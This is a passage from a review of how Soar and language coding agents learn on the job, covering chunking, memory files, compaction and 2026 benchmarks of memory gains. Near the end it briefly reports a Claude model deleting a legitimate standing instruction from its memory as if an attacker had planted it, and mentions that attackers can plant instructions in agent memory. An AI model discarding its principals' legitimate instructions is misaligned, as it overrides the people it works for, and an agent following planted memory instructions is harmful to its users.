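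One response is to delete unused rules. Kennedy and De Jong's modified Soar forgets a rule after it has gone unused for a set time. A rule's age alone would be a poor guide to whether to delete it, because the physics agent mostly used rules it had just learned but also used rules from every earlier part of the run. Forgetting unused rules suits chunking because losing a chunk usually slows the agent down without removing an ability. The agent still has the knowledge it originally reasoned from, so it can reach the same impasse, repeat the reasoning and learn the rule again.

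However, the agent can't rebuild a forgotten rule by reasoning if the rule's numeric estimate came from months of rewards, or if the rule was based on an episode the agent no longer has. Time since last use is also a poor measure of importance. It favours a rule that saves a trivial step every morning over one needed in a rare emergency, when the agent may not have time to work out the answer again.

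### Facts and episodes

Soar's other long-term memories grow too, but they don't slow rule matching, because rules match only against working memory. Laird says Soar keeps facts in a separate store because matching takes significantly more computation as working memory grows. A large store of facts or episodes therefore slows an agent mainly when the agent searches it.

An agent that records an episode every 50 milliseconds accumulates about 1.7 million a day, and more than 50 million in 30 days, the length of the longest runs that Laird mentions. As the total grows, only old episodes take longer to retrieve. *Extending Semantic and Episodic Memory*, a set of slides on Soar's memory research, reports tests with tens of millions of episodes, equivalent to days of real time. For many tasks and many kinds of description used for retrieval, it didn't slow down significantly. The method relies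 on the world changing little from one episode to the next and on descriptions that fit few episodes. It works better for a robot in a quiet building than for an agent whose entire input changes on every cycle, although an agent can leave fast-changing sensor data out of its episodes.

For semantic memory, the main difficulty is choosing among many facts that fit the same description, using recency and frequency scores that keep changing. The slides describe an approximate way to compute these scores that made retrieval 30 to 100 times as fast as earlier algorithms, with more than 90% validity. The approximation sometimes returns a different fact from the one an exact calculation would choose.

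Working memory has to stay small. Soar can automatically remove items the agent hasn't used for a while, but according to Laird's comparison of Soar and ACT-R, agents rarely rely on this because their own reasoning usually removes what they no longer need.

Laird reports that some agents have stayed within the real-time limit with tens of millions of items in memory. Soar can run hundreds or thousands of times faster than the 50-millisecond human cycle, so most agents have plenty of time to spare. The remaining risk is that an awkward search or a rule that takes a lot of computation occasionally makes a cycle very slow, which the average cycle time won't show.

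### Wrong and over-general rules

A fast rule can still be wrong, because chunking builds its conditions from a trace of the reasoning and leaves out anything that influenced the result but doesn't appear in the trace. The rule is then over-general and fires in situations where the original reasoning would have reached a different answer.

Suppose the build agent has to choose between two compilers in a substate. Its numeric estimates slightly favour the older one, and the build it simulates with that compiler succeeds. The trace contains the project and the compiler but not the estimates that settled the choice. A chunk learned from this trace would always prefer the older compiler for this project, even after further experience had reversed the estimates, so Soar doesn't chunk decisions settled by numeric preferences. Laird plans to relax this restriction by adding such rules once the agent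 has enough experience to make them very likely correct.

Soar's developers have also rebuilt chunking from scratch, and the guarantee against over-general rules comes from this new version, called explanation-based behavior summarization. Attempts to make rules faster to match can make them over-general. Doorenbos mentions earlier work outside Soar that dropped all but a few of a rule's conditions to save matching time, and a rule with fewer conditions fires in more situations.

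A Soar agent that reasons badly still learns bad rules. The job-shop scheduler in Doorenbos's study asks a human supervisor which job to schedule next, guesses why the advice was right, and stores the guess for similar cases. If the guess is wrong, the scheduler will apply it to later schedules. A correct rule can also go out of date. Dispatcher turns the answers to database queries into rules so that it doesn't have to look them up again. That was safe in the experiment because the database was fixed, but in a real organisation people change jobs, and the rule would keep supplying the old answer.

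Correcting such a rule is harder than correcting a line in a file. In the version of Soar that Tambe and colleagues describe, chunking adds rules but never changes or deletes them, and the agent can't read the rules it has, so it has to learn new ones that override the bad one. The concept learners in Doorenbos's study are designed to do this. Their early rules test only a few features and are often too general, later rules test more, and the program tries the most specific rules first. The added rules improve accuracy by correcting early mistakes, but they also increase the matching load. The random-order version learned 119,902 rules from 120,000 examples.

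### Which learning belongs on every cycle

The case for recording episodes automatically is much stronger than the case for creating rules automatically. A useless episode takes up some storage and may slightly lengthen a later search, whereas a useless rule can slow down unrelated decisions, and a wrong one changes what the agent does. An agent can therefore reasonably record something on every cycle, but it needs some way to decide which results should become permanent rules.

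The agent doesn't have to decide which learned rules to keep in the middle of a task. PRODIGY measured how its rules performed in use, Kennedy and De Jong's Soar deletes idle rules, and Laird proposes waiting for more evidence before adding uncertain ones. In each case, the agent can keep acting, and a fixed procedure judges what it learned later, when more evidence is available. This keeps Newell's idea that storage shouldn't require deliberate effort, but drops the assumption that everything worth storing is worth keeping.

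Other Soar researchers told Kennedy and De Jong that they often ran Soar with learning switched off. They wanted to model how people solve problems, and they switched learning off because chunking made the program's behaviour difficult to understand, not because of speed.

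## What changes and what stays fixed when a language agent runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a frozen model, so what it learns on the job has to exist as text.

### One cycle of a coding agent

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a session where a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first decision cycle (Anthropic calls it a turn), the agent runs the tests and three fail. On the second it reads the file and its tests, and on the third it edits the file and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth it only writes a message to the user, which ends the loop.

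The third cycle works like this:

1. The harness assembles the prompt, which now includes the test output and the contents of both files from the first two cycles.
2. The model computes a response. Its weights are the same as on the first cycle, but it now has the error messages and the code in its input.
3. The response contains two tool calls, one to edit the file and one to rerun the tests. The harness checks that the user's settings permit them and runs them in order.
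4. The harness appends the results to the conversation, so the next prompt includes the edit and the passing tests.

The cycle also changed something outside the agent, because the corrected file stays on disk. A coding agent can preserve some lessons this way without any memory system. In the build-flag example, the agent could add the flag to the build script, and it wouldn't need to remember the problem in later sessions.

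### Compaction and memory files

When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, which is a million tokens on most current Claude models, Claude Code automatically compacts it into a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear. Claude Code also reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's memory from disk, and re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. According to Anthropic, a file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path.

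Two kinds of text carry knowledge into the next session. Users write CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. The model writes the other kind, which Anthropic calls auto memory. These notes cover the user's preferences, corrections, project decisions that the code doesn't reveal, and where to find outside information. The model saves only what it judges would be useful in a future conversation, so it doesn't save something every session. It skips anything it could work out from the code, including debugging fixes.

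The build flag is a borderline case under this policy. The model could treat it as a debugging fix and not save it, or save it as a fact about the project that isn't evident from the code. Anthropic advises users to record build commands in CLAUDE.md themselves, and a user can also ask the agent to remember the flag.

A new session starts with an empty conversation. The harness loads CLAUDE.md and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever limit comes first. Longer notes are in separate files that the model opens when it judges it needs them. A lesson in those files is therefore used only if the model chooses to write it down and later chooses to look it up. Even then, the model treats the note as information and may not follow it. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what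 the model decides. A hook is the closest thing in Claude Code to a Soar rule, but users set up hooks, whereas Soar creates rules from its own reasoning.

Claude Code automatically writes every message, tool call and result to a transcript on the user's machine, much as Soar stores an episode after every decision. But a new session does not load the old transcripts, and the harness deletes them after a set period.

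Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes more use of its records. OpenAI's *Memories* describes an optional feature, off by default, that carries preferences, conventions and known pitfalls from earlier sessions into later ones. The agent doesn't have to choose to write these memories as it works, because Codex extracts them in the background once a session has been idle long enough, skipping sessions that are very short or still active (Vaughan, 2026, *From Reactive to Proactive*). In April 2026 the default wait was 12 hours (Vaughan, 2026, *Memory Lifecycle Management*). This learning is automatic but delayed, so it resembles processing the day's events at night more than learning on every cycle.

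The table shows what lasts in Claude Code.

| | Next cycle | Next session | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| Conversation | Stays, but compaction may shorten it | Starts empty unless someone resumes the old session | Lasts only as long as the session |
| Transcript | Grows | Stays on disk for a limited time but does not load | Stays on disk for a limited time |
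| CLAUDE.md | Stays | Loads in full | Stays, but may need rewriting |
| Memory files | Stay | The index loads up to its limit, and the model can open the rest | Stay, but may need rewriting |
| Edited project files | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The last column shows an advantage of storing lessons as text. Each memory directory belongs to a project on one machine, not to a model, so a new model can read its predecessor's notes. Lessons trained into the old model's weights would be harder to transfer, and separate weights for each user would also be expensive. Still, the same text can suit one model better than the next. Claude Code has an audit command that checks for problems such as instructions written for older models.

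### Learning as a chosen action

Sumers and colleagues treat learning as one of the actions an agent can select, and they count only writes to long-term memory as learning. Each decision cycle begins with planning, in which the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to propose and evaluate candidate actions.

Their definition covers very different operations. Reflexion, an agent that reviews its own failures, might store the sentence "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for its next attempt. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves working pieces of code as skills. An agent could also fine-tune its model by training the weights further on new examples, but because this was expensive, the studies in their survey fixed the schedule in advance. Sumers and colleagues think agents might eventually decide when to fine-tune.

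Sumers and colleagues see this variety as a strength. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent usually has one built-in way of learning, whereas a language agent can save a fact as a sentence and a procedure as code. Having this choice also offers some protection, because they consider writing new procedures much riskier than writing new facts. A bad procedure can introduce bugs or subvert the designers' intentions, so there is a case for deliberating before writing one.

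Learning can take up a cycle that the agent could have used for the task. This drawback is smaller in current coding agents because a model can request several tool calls in one cycle. It can write a note and rerun a build together, but it still has to choose to write the note.

The harness can also start learning, so a language model doesn't have to choose to learn. This happens with the background process in Codex and in Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a village whose inhabitants are language agents. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, rate learning in Generative Agents as semi-automatic. A periodic process evaluates the agents' experiences and saves some of them, for example by triggering a reflection after every 100 observations. A fixed interval is a cruder trigger than an impasse, but it doesn't rely on the agent to notice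 that it should learn.

### Whether in-context learning counts

Defenders of language agents can reply that these agents already learn on every cycle. If a build with an older compiler fails, the agent can try something else on the next cycle without anyone having to decide that the error is worth keeping.

Sumers and colleagues would classify this as an update to working memory, not as learning. That classification follows from their definitions, so it is more informative to apply the four conditions for integrating learning with performance drawn from Soar's mechanisms.

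In-context learning easily meets two of them. The agent can use what it has just observed on the next cycle, sooner than ACT-R can use a newly compiled rule. The agent's activity also triggers the change, because the harness appends every tool result to the context.

The condition that learning take a bounded amount of time on each cycle is harder to meet. If the first prompt has P₀ tokens and each cycle adds k more, the prompt on cycle n has

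$$P_n = P_0 + (n-1)k$$

If the prompt starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per cycle, it reaches 218,000 tokens on cycle 100 and a million on cycle 491. The model's inputs over the first 100 cycles total 11.9 million tokens, because each call includes the earlier conversation again. Anthropic caches the unchanged parts of the prompt, which makes repeated input cheaper and faster to process, but the input still grows. This is a version of Soar's utility problem, since everything the agent retains adds a little to the input on each later cycle, whether or not it helps. The context window limits the growth, and the harness keeps the prompt below that limit by discarding detail.

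The remaining condition is that learning continues during activity, with no separate learning phase. In-context learning meets this condition only within a session. Compaction interrupts the work to reorganise what the agent has learned, and the agent loses anything unsaved when the session ends.

Claude Code can resume an old session with its earlier context, so users end sessions partly out of habit and could keep one going indefinitely. That session would still fill its context window, though, and each later compaction would summarise a history that already contains an earlier summary. A larger window only delays this. One long session also doesn't help an agent that divides its work. Claude Code can delegate a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window that returns only its final response. If the subagent spends an hour finding the build flag and reports only that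 the build now works, the main agent never learns about the flag.

The agent retains a record of what happened, not a rule that gives the answer, so the model has to work out what that record implies on every later cycle. The model can draw a different conclusion when circumstances change, but the agent depends on it to find the relevant line among hundreds of thousands of tokens and interpret it correctly each time.

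The simplest version of the thesis is therefore false, because language agents do learn in context from what they do as they do it. But they mostly lack a way to keep what they learn without a person or the model choosing to save it.

### What language agents have borrowed from cognitive architectures

Wray and colleagues look for solutions that appear in many cognitive architectures and check whether language agents have adopted them. The three researchers come from the Soar tradition, and Laird is one of Soar's creators, so their list reflects what people in that tradition consider important.

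Language agents have a good deal in common with cognitive architectures. They observe, decide and act in a loop, break large tasks into smaller ones, and manage a limited short-term memory. Some also have separate stores for facts, past events and procedures. This list deliberately includes partial versions of these features. For example, ReAct, an influential early method that alternates written reasoning with actions, follows the usual loop but has no step in which the agent explicitly commits to a plan.

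Wray and colleagues name two patterns that were not yet mainstream in 2025. One is reconsideration, which means checking whether an earlier commitment still makes sense. Soar does something similar for one type of item in working memory, which it automatically removes when the reasons for it no longer hold. A line in a memory file has no such link to its reasons. If somebody repairs the build script, the note about the flag stays until the agent or a person notices it is out of date. Claude Code records when the agent last changed a note, but that date doesn't show whether the note is still true.

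The other missing pattern is knowledge compilation, the general name for chunking in Soar and production compilation in ACT-R. It should be valuable for language agents because their reasoning takes a lot of computation. Wray and colleagues estimate that ReAct at least doubles the number of model calls by separating thought from action, and that newer reasoning models need much more computation per answer.

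Several systems come close to compiling knowledge while they work, as Soar and ACT-R do. Voyager compiles its reasoning into code. Reflexion saves its reflections, but they help mainly with further attempts at the same task. Wray and colleagues consider ExpeL the nearest match because it extracts general lessons in plain language from records of earlier attempts, although it does this in a separate training stage. They also predict that language agents will develop their own utility problem once compilation becomes common. Their paper compares the systems conceptually and reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap but does not show that filling it would make agents better.

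### Separate mechanisms without Soar's full sequence

A later review, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026), finds that research systems have moved further. It compares ten cognitive architectures with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 specialised systems. It grades how fully a modern system implements each older mechanism, from D0 for a resemblance to D4. At D3, a defined event makes the system carry out the control step automatically. At D4, the results also change how the system controls itself in future, so storing text alone doesn't qualify. The review found a system at D3 or above for nine of the ten architectures, and at D4 for six.

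Fan and Lan found parts of Soar's sequence, from impasse through substate to compiled rule, in different systems, but none of the systems in their review connects all the steps. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up ways to recover from them. Shepherd lets an agent return to an earlier point and try something on a separate branch, leaving the original intact. Reflexion and AgentHER change later behaviour in response to failures.

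The build flag shows why the connection could matter. An agent might classify the build error correctly, experiment safely on a separate branch and write down that the flag works, but unless it also records which facts the solution depended on, it may add the flag to projects that don't need it. Chunking obtains those conditions from its trace of the reasoning. In a language agent, they are usually part of a sentence whose meaning depends on how the model later interprets it. Fan and Lan give this instability as one reason so few systems join the pieces. Another is that separate components control memory, tools and error recovery, with no shared record of the agent's state.

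One person assigned the grades, and Fan and Lan call them provisional until a second coder has checked them. Fan and Lan recorded the most advanced example they found for each mechanism, so the grades don't show how common a mechanism is. The eight general frameworks don't include Claude Code or Codex. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that no system combines the steps. Fan and Lan originally identified six missing combinations, then found that a system called GraSP already implemented one of them, which concerned choosing, checking and repairing learned skills.

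The review also does not show that agents need Soar's full sequence. Fan and Lan propose testing the sequence against simpler recovery systems that use the same model, tools and budget. They would consider it a failure if it misdiagnosed problems, corrupted the original state, stored unsafe rules or did not reduce repeated mistakes.

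## Learning by writing text: memory files, playbooks and their measured gains

Methods for turning a language agent's experience into text differ in what triggers the writing, what they keep and how they choose what to put back into the prompt. Since mid-2026, several benchmarks have measured how much the stored text helps.

### How agents write and retrieve lessons

The simplest method leaves the whole history in the prompt, so neither the model nor the harness has to choose what to keep. The method works only while the history fits in the context window.

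With a notepad, the model chooses what to keep. In the version that Asawa, Glaze and colleagues tested in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the model updates a set of structured notes at every step, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next step. In the build-flag example, the agent would add one line after the build succeeds, and would then have to keep that line in every later revision of the notes.

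Mem0, a separate memory system that developers can attach to an agent, automates the selection.

1. After each step, it extracts statements that may be useful later, such as "this project builds only with a certain flag".
2. It stores each statement as a separate memory.
3. At the next step, it compares the current situation with the stored memories and puts the most similar ones into the prompt. Asawa and colleagues set the number at ten.

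Systems like this usually compare texts by converting each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But the memory most similar to a problem may not be the one that solves it. If the build fails with an error about a missing header file, the ten closest memories may all be about header files, and the system may not retrieve the note about the flag that fixes the build.

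ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each completed task, so a discovery can't enter the playbook until the task that produced it is finished. The lessons in such systems can be general. Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, a related method, gives the example of an agent that gets stuck loading more and more results on a web page. The agent could record only which button loads more results, or it could record that it should check which page it is on before loading anything. The broader lesson is useful in more situations, but a single failure fits many broad lessons, and the agent has to pick the right one.

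Agents' memories can also be consolidated between sessions instead of during a task. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganises the memories. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or review the changes first.

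Dreaming reviews many sessions, so it can detect that a mistake is recurring when no single agent would. For example, if three agents have each lost an hour to the same build, a review of all three sessions can reveal the pattern. But a fourth agent that starts before the next scheduled review will still have the same problem. OpenAI's background extraction of memories in Codex has the same kind of delay.

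Vendors report large gains from memory. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, but the quotation includes no baseline or task count. Controlled comparisons show much smaller gains.

### How Continual Learning Bench measures gain

Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, gives an agent a sequence of related problems in each of six domains. The problems share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them.

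In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries per question. The score for a correct answer is the fraction of those 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that has learned these conventions needs far fewer queries for later questions.

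After question 20, a database migration adds a column of updated electronics prices, among other changes, and leaves the old column in place. A query that relies on the old column still runs and returns a number, so the agent gets no error message. The repaired build script can mislead the agent in a similar way.

| Domain | Problems | Hidden structure | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
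| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | More channels become active in two later stages |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues | Where a project keeps its code and how to test it | A second project replaces the first after nine issues |
| Disease forecasting | 20 reports | Which factors determine survival | A new study with different variables starts every four reports |
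| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and formats | The migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed betting policy | The opponent changes four times, and two earlier ones return |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The visible store and the irrelevant data columns |

Two or three experts in each domain checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help. The migration makes some of the agent's knowledge false, whereas in radio monitoring the correct list of channels never changes and the agent just sees more of it over time.

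For each problem, Asawa and colleagues compare a system's score with its accumulated experience to the same system's score without it. The difference is the gain. To combine domains with different scales, they divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 0.90. Its normalised gain is

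$$\frac{0.55 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = 0.30$$

so experience gave it 30% of the improvement that was still available. In the real database task, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 0.205 without experience and 0.551 with it. The maximum is 1, which makes the normalised gain 43.6%.

Subtracting the baseline keeps a strong model from getting credit for what it could already do, but it can also favour a system that starts with a low score. In disease forecasting, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain but the lowest final score. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system against the same reference, GPT-5.4 without experience.

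### Full history against dedicated memory

The table gives results averaged over all six domains, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain. Claude Code and Codex each worked through a whole domain in one long conversation, with compaction.

| Model | Method | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
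| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
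| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

Even the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, missed about three quarters of the improvement available to it. GPT-5.4 allows the fairest comparison between methods because it was tested with nearly all of them. With that model, ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history and gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. Their results support this for ACE and, with two of the three models tested, for the notepad, but not for Mem0, which matched the full history at the same cost.

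The intervals also understate the uncertainty in the gains. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it, and the intervals reflect only the variation among the runs with experience.

The design also favours keeping the full history in the prompt. The longest sequence has 120 short poker hands, so much of the history fits. Memory systems are mainly meant for histories that are too long to fit, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that deployed agents may face much longer sequences. Their result is a good reason not to summarise a history that still fits, but it is weak evidence about how to handle a history of six months of work.

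The averages also combine very different results across domains. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all systems in sales forecasting, where agents could also save code and fitted models. In poker, the same combination won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) without experience and only 115 with it. Sonnet with its full history won 340, so the drop came from the notes rather than from remembering earlier hands. ACE had the highest score in bug fixing but barely improved in radio monitoring, perhaps because an exact list of frequencies does not fit well into a playbook of lessons.

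Bug fixing is the domain closest to the build flag example, since an agent should learn from experience where the code is and which test commands work. Mem0 had the largest gain, about 3 points out of a possible 19. Claude Code gained 0.7 points, well within its margin of error, and Codex did slightly worse with experience than without it in its only run. At least with these models, earlier work on a project did not reliably help a coding agent fix the next bug in it.

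### Early beliefs and recent scores

Agents in the benchmark often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. This is a serious weakness for text memory, because the agent rereads a belief stored in a note on every later problem. It is hard to fix by making agents more responsive to feedback, since the same agents sometimes revised beliefs on very little evidence.

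After scoring 0.945 for its previous forecasts, one agent in the sales task decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its score fell to 0.936, so it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Each score summarises 75 separate forecasts, so a change of 0.009 is almost no evidence about demand for one bed frame.

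In another run, an agent kept relevant information but did not use it. By the fifteenth report in the disease task, it had seen earlier studies that measured family history, education and other variables missing from the current one. It decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to a different study and gave all of them the same survival estimates.

Asawa and colleagues also measured gains separately for the first problem after each change, when an agent has only its older knowledge, and for later problems, when it has had fresh feedback. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history gained almost nothing on the first problems. They mostly adapted to the current stretch of problems, and that learning did not carry over to the next. Sonnet with a notepad carried the most learning across changes but adapted less well to new information. The first-problem estimates rest on little data, since few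 problems immediately follow a change.

### Newer models

Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures differ somewhat from the paper's. Sonnet 4.6 with full history and Claude Code tie at 24.1%, and ACE scores 7.7%, lower than in the paper. Mem0 scores 22.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with full history at 18.9%, which is another reason not to treat full history as the clear winner.

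A different test shows that newer models have become better at learning through notes. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the opening of an obscure board game ten times and can keep notes in a directory. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two games. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the same model's score when it plays only two games and both count.

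When an outside firm audited the benchmark in July 2026, these learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Extending the run to 18 games had little effect. The scores reflect compaction summaries as well as notes, because an agent's history outgrows the context several times per game.

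The auditors found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this on their own.

Epoch AI's results also show that keeping a long raw history can help or hurt, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the limit of the context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

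### Revision or learning in the Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses longer professional assignments. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and each level is a new assignment in the same job. In one task, a team maintains an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the team has missed, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and finally writes notices for customers. Later levels use the results of earlier ones.

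An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failed. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average. The weights stay frozen, while the harness keeps its memories and skills across all 120 tasks.

Seventeen combinations of model and harness took the exam twice. The first run allowed one submission per level. In the second, agents whose submission failed received feedback on the type of problem and could revise and resubmit once. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second, when it fully completed 28 tasks. The median improvement across the 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

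That improvement doesn't need any learning across tasks. Imagine an agent with no memory that passes each level it reaches with probability p. On average, it passes this share of the five levels:

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

With p = 0.5, the share is 19.4%, close to the actual first-run median of 20.3%. If revision fixes 14% of failed submissions, the chance of passing a level rises to 0.57 and the share to 24.9%, a gain of 5.5 points from revision alone.

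The same calculation explains a pattern that could be mistaken for accumulated learning. In the exam, the median relative improvement in pass rates was 22.5% at the second level and 75% at the fifth. For the imaginary agent, the figures are 30% and 93%, only because a small advantage at each level compounds over five levels. Real agents may also learn from the feedback, but the comparison can't separate that learning from revision. According to the exam's report, measuring the knowledge agents retain across tasks would require a matched run that resets the harness before each task.

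For the same reason, 47.7% is not a measure of learning. An agent can fail a level because it forgot an earlier lesson or because it never had the skill. The exam does show that the harness matters a great deal when the weights are fixed. Given a chance to revise, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. But the two harnesses may differ in more than memory.

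### A faster start without a better result

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of agents on sequences of three to five related machine-learning research problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One version continued the same session and kept its files, while the other started afresh on every problem.

Qin and colleagues measured speed by tracking the best solution found so far over the whole time limit, counting zero until the agent had a valid one. Experience raised this score for all five agents, by 3.0 to 21.3 points on a 100-point scale. But it improved the final result substantially only for Sonnet 4.6, by 7.6 points, and the other four changed by less than one point in either direction. On average, agents with experience led by 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 points at the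 deadline.

Most of the advantage came from reaching a first valid solution sooner, by more than eight minutes for Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3. Some agents also produced a better first solution. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for both head starts, every agent did worse with experience than without it, so experience did not make agents better at improving a solution they already had. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, and when they repeated the runs for one agent, its speed gain varied by up to 7.1 points, so the smallest gains are weak evidence.

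A continued session contains code and logs as well as lessons, so Qin and colleagues also tested written lessons on their own, using a sequence of energy-forecasting problems. After each problem, the agent wrote "insight cards" that recorded a claim, the evidence for it, when it applied and when it might fail. Fresh agents then received either cards from earlier problems in the sequence, cards from an unrelated sequence, or no cards.

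For three of the four agents reported, relevant cards led to a better first solution than unrelated cards but slowed the search that followed. For Sonnet 4.6, the effects were reversed. Relevant and unrelated cards improved the final results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts compared with no cards, so some of the benefit may come from general reminders about how to work rather than knowledge of the problem. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet on a weaker type of forecasting model.

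These results partly depend on how much the problems in a sequence have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary task sequences with controlled ones, built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks. Memory designs performed similarly on the ordinary sequences but differed more clearly on the controlled ones. A small gain on an ordinary sequence may therefore mean only that it offered little to reuse. However, the study also found cases where memory made agents worse, as it did in poker, so storing experience is not a safe default even when there is little to learn.

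### What text carries well and what it loses

Text works best for a lesson that fits in a sentence and applies unchanged to the next job, such as the units in a database column or the build flag. The agent can use such a note on its next decision cycle, and a person can read and correct it.

Recording where a lesson applies is harder. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave an agent 12 rounds of code repairs from several recurring families of problems. The agent proposed new skills and stored those that passed execution tests. With the same stored skills, limiting retrieval to those learned from the current problem's family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

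In 27 further pairs of runs, an agent with a separate memory for each task family beat one with a single shared memory by 0.063 and one that never updated its memory by 0.055. Updating a shared memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating it. Separate memories work only if the agent or its designer knows which family a new task belongs to.

Writing good notes is also harder for models than using them. Letta, which sells software for agents with long-term memory, built a private benchmark from failures it had seen in deployed agents. In one test, an agent whose memory contains three dated corrections about ordering for an office receives a new complaint. Claude Fable 5 wrote a general rule that covered the complaints, while the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna added a fourth dated correction. In another, a rule is scattered across three places, and weaker models made minimal edits that left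 contradictory versions behind. Another language model graded these tests, and Letta has a commercial interest in the problem, but Epoch AI's auditors found much the same faults in the notes from the board game.

A correct and current note may help little if the model has to combine it with other information. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which uses news events, changes to programming interfaces and users' changing preferences. Its questions require a system to replace outdated facts, connect new facts with old ones, notice when an unmentioned fact matters, and recognise what it doesn't know. Systems that retrieve stored text and systems that train on the new information both failed in systematic ways.

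The model also has to accept the note. In one of Letta's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a legitimate standing instruction in its own memory for one planted by an attacker and deleted it. A model can make this mistake because a plain note does not prove who wrote it or why. Some suspicion is still reasonable, since attackers can plant instructions in an agent's memory.

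## Whether missing online learning limits long tasks

People who think frozen models hold agents back are often thinking of a job rather than a single task. An employee who is slow in the first week may improve enough to be hard to replace by the sixth month. Finishing one long task is different from getting better over many tasks, and the evidence from 2026 is much stronger on the first.

### Workers who improve on the job

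Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays, and rated the models five out of ten.

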